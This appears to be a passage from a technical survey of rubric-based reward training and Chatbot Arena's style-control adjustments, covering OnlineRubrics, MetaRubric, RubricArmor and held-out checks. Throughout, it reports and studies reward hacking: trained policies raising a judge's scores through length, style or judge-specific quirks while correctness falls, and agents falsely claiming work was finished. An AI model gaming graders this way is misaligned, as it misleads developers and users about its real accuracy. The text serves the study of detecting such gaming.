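Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by more than 16 points, but the entire gain disappeared after adjusting for length. OnlineRubrics improved on fixed rubrics by 8.6 points in the ordinary win rate, 2.4 points in the length-controlled win rate, and 1.9 points in GPQA accuracy. The new criteria seem to have helped somewhat, but the judge's preference rose far more than measured correctness.

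The instructions for writing criteria limit what the method can catch, because the language model must base every new criterion on one of the two answers rather than on its own knowledge. If both answers tell the man on warfarin to take ibuprofen, the comparison is unlikely to produce a criterion against it. In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, a model trained with OnlineRubrics still lost about nine in ten comparisons with its untrained version.

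### Rewording criteria and asking for evidence

Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric because judges had given credit for deleted content. For each criterion, the judge separately scores from 0 to 1 whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. An answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study contains the requested kind of information but still scores low because the number is wrong.

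Each training prompt also has a second version in which one important fact differs, such as the patient's age. The second version has its own rubric, so a generic answer that ignores age can't satisfy the criteria that depend on it. For open-ended questions, a small separate model then tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. The reward falls if the small model can't find the facts it needs. This gives some protection against a lenient judge, although the small model may miss a false claim that appears alongside the expected facts.

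After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a rewrite only if the change brings the judge's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the original meaning is preserved.

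PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, measures accuracy without relying on a judge's taste. Compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three small models. Other training algorithms achieved most of this gain. MetaRubric's lead over the best of them was 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, and 0.2 points is one question in a test of 500. Each setting was run only once, so these leads could easily be due to chance.

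Retraining a model from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric worked poorly. The model scored 9.04 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 before training, 10.56 with ordinary GRPO and 13.02 with the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria need to match the mistakes the model is currently making. If so, a finished rubric would be less useful to other developers than the procedure that produced it.

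### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that searches for weaknesses in a rubric before training. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate quality check confirms the defect, another step revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

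The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, RubricArmor's rubrics chose the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the next best method. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement didn't come from adding many more criteria.

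Having the attacker write out the bad answers affected the result. When it only described possible weaknesses, the result was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the repairs penalized good answers for faults they didn't have.

The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small models. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. GPT-4.1 judged overall quality in all of these comparisons, so they don't show whether the trained models made fewer factual errors. By default, the same language model also filled every RubricArmor role except applying the rubric. It can repair the rubric on Paris because it has the correct information about where Paris is. If the attacker and the quality check shared a factual error, that error would pass into training uncorrected, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality check's errors can carry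 over into the rubric.

### Correcting votes for length and layout

Public leaderboards can't choose expert voters or control what they check, so some of them adjust the votes afterwards. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced such an adjustment, called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Arena normally estimates a strength for every model from its wins and losses, using the same curve that developers use to fit reward models. Style control adds a term for the difference in length:

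probability that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference)

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here σ is that curve, and γ measures how much voters respond to length. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

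Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added adjustments for emoji and emotional tone. The coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for both headings and a very positive tone. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual, an advantage of one standard deviation in length would win 56% of votes between two equally strong models, and the same advantage in headings would win less than 51%. The extra adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena had already said, in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised this version to optimise for human preference.

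The adjustments have kept changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to unadjusted scores in August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and it corrected for both. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

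These corrections can't supply a judgement that voters never made. Suppose voters choose model P over model Q 60% of the time, partly because P writes longer answers and partly because they miss its false claims. P's lead is about 0.41 in log-odds. If length accounts for 0.24 of that, correcting for it leaves 0.17, which still gives P 54% of the votes. The remainder counts as P's strength, although it may come from the false claims that voters missed. Adding a term for confidence would remove the average effect of a confident tone, but it couldn't identify which confident claims were false.

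The correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may accompany real quality, as when a model writes out its reasoning. Votes alone can't show how much of the preference for length was deserved.

Frick and colleagues ran an experiment that roughly tests whether style control brings a ranking closer to correctness. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted its copy's score better than its ability to pick correct answers did. Controlling the scores for style didn't change how well that ability predicted them. If style control had uncovered voters' judgements of accuracy, we would expect the prediction to improve, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

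Length was a poor guide to correctness in the same data. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, a baseline that used only verbosity picked the correct one 46% of the time on average, and 31% of the time in programming. Correcting for length therefore removes a misleading cue without adding a useful one.

Arena has also started to measure signals from real tasks, such as users' corrections, through Agent Arena, which it launched in June 2026. In October it added an index of failures that includes false attribution and false claims that work was finished. This kind of measure can count a failure even when the user was pleased with the result.

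### Keeping some checks out of training

Each of these remedies can miss errors, so a developer needs a way to notice when accuracy falls. Developers usually hold out part of the evaluation and never use it in the reward. For medical advice, the held-out part might be criteria written by physicians for judging whether the advice is correct and safe.

New criteria may not be enough if the judge stays the same. In the Rubric Dropout experiment, training did not use HealthBench-Hard's criteria, yet the scores GPT-4o-mini gave on them kept rising while those Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fell. The policy had learned to get higher scores from GPT-4o-mini even on questions and rubrics that were not used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, too, a judge related to the training judge recorded a much smaller fall than an unrelated judge did.

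A better judge with the same rubric can also miss the problem, as Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge did, because the rubric doesn't penalise errors it doesn't cover. The check therefore needs a different grader and criteria that penalise false statements, and it has to run during training. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at about twenty times that of GPT-4o-mini. That is too expensive for every training answer but affordable every 20 steps.

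Such a check may help more than dropout. In medicine, the largest model's best score was 31.2% with the full rubric and 31.5% with half of it hidden. A developer who watched the stronger judge's scores and stopped training near step 240 would have got a model that scored almost as well, without hiding any of the rubric. The final training rewards were 98.0% and 97.6%, so they would have given the developer no reason to stop.

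A held-out check gradually becomes less useful if developers use it to choose among many versions of a model, because the chosen version may be the one that best exploits the check's weaknesses. Developers can keep a second set of questions for the final decision and replace it regularly. Experts should settle the answers to some of these questions in advance, including some where the most appealing answer is wrong, so that a mistake counts against the model even if every grader finds it convincing.
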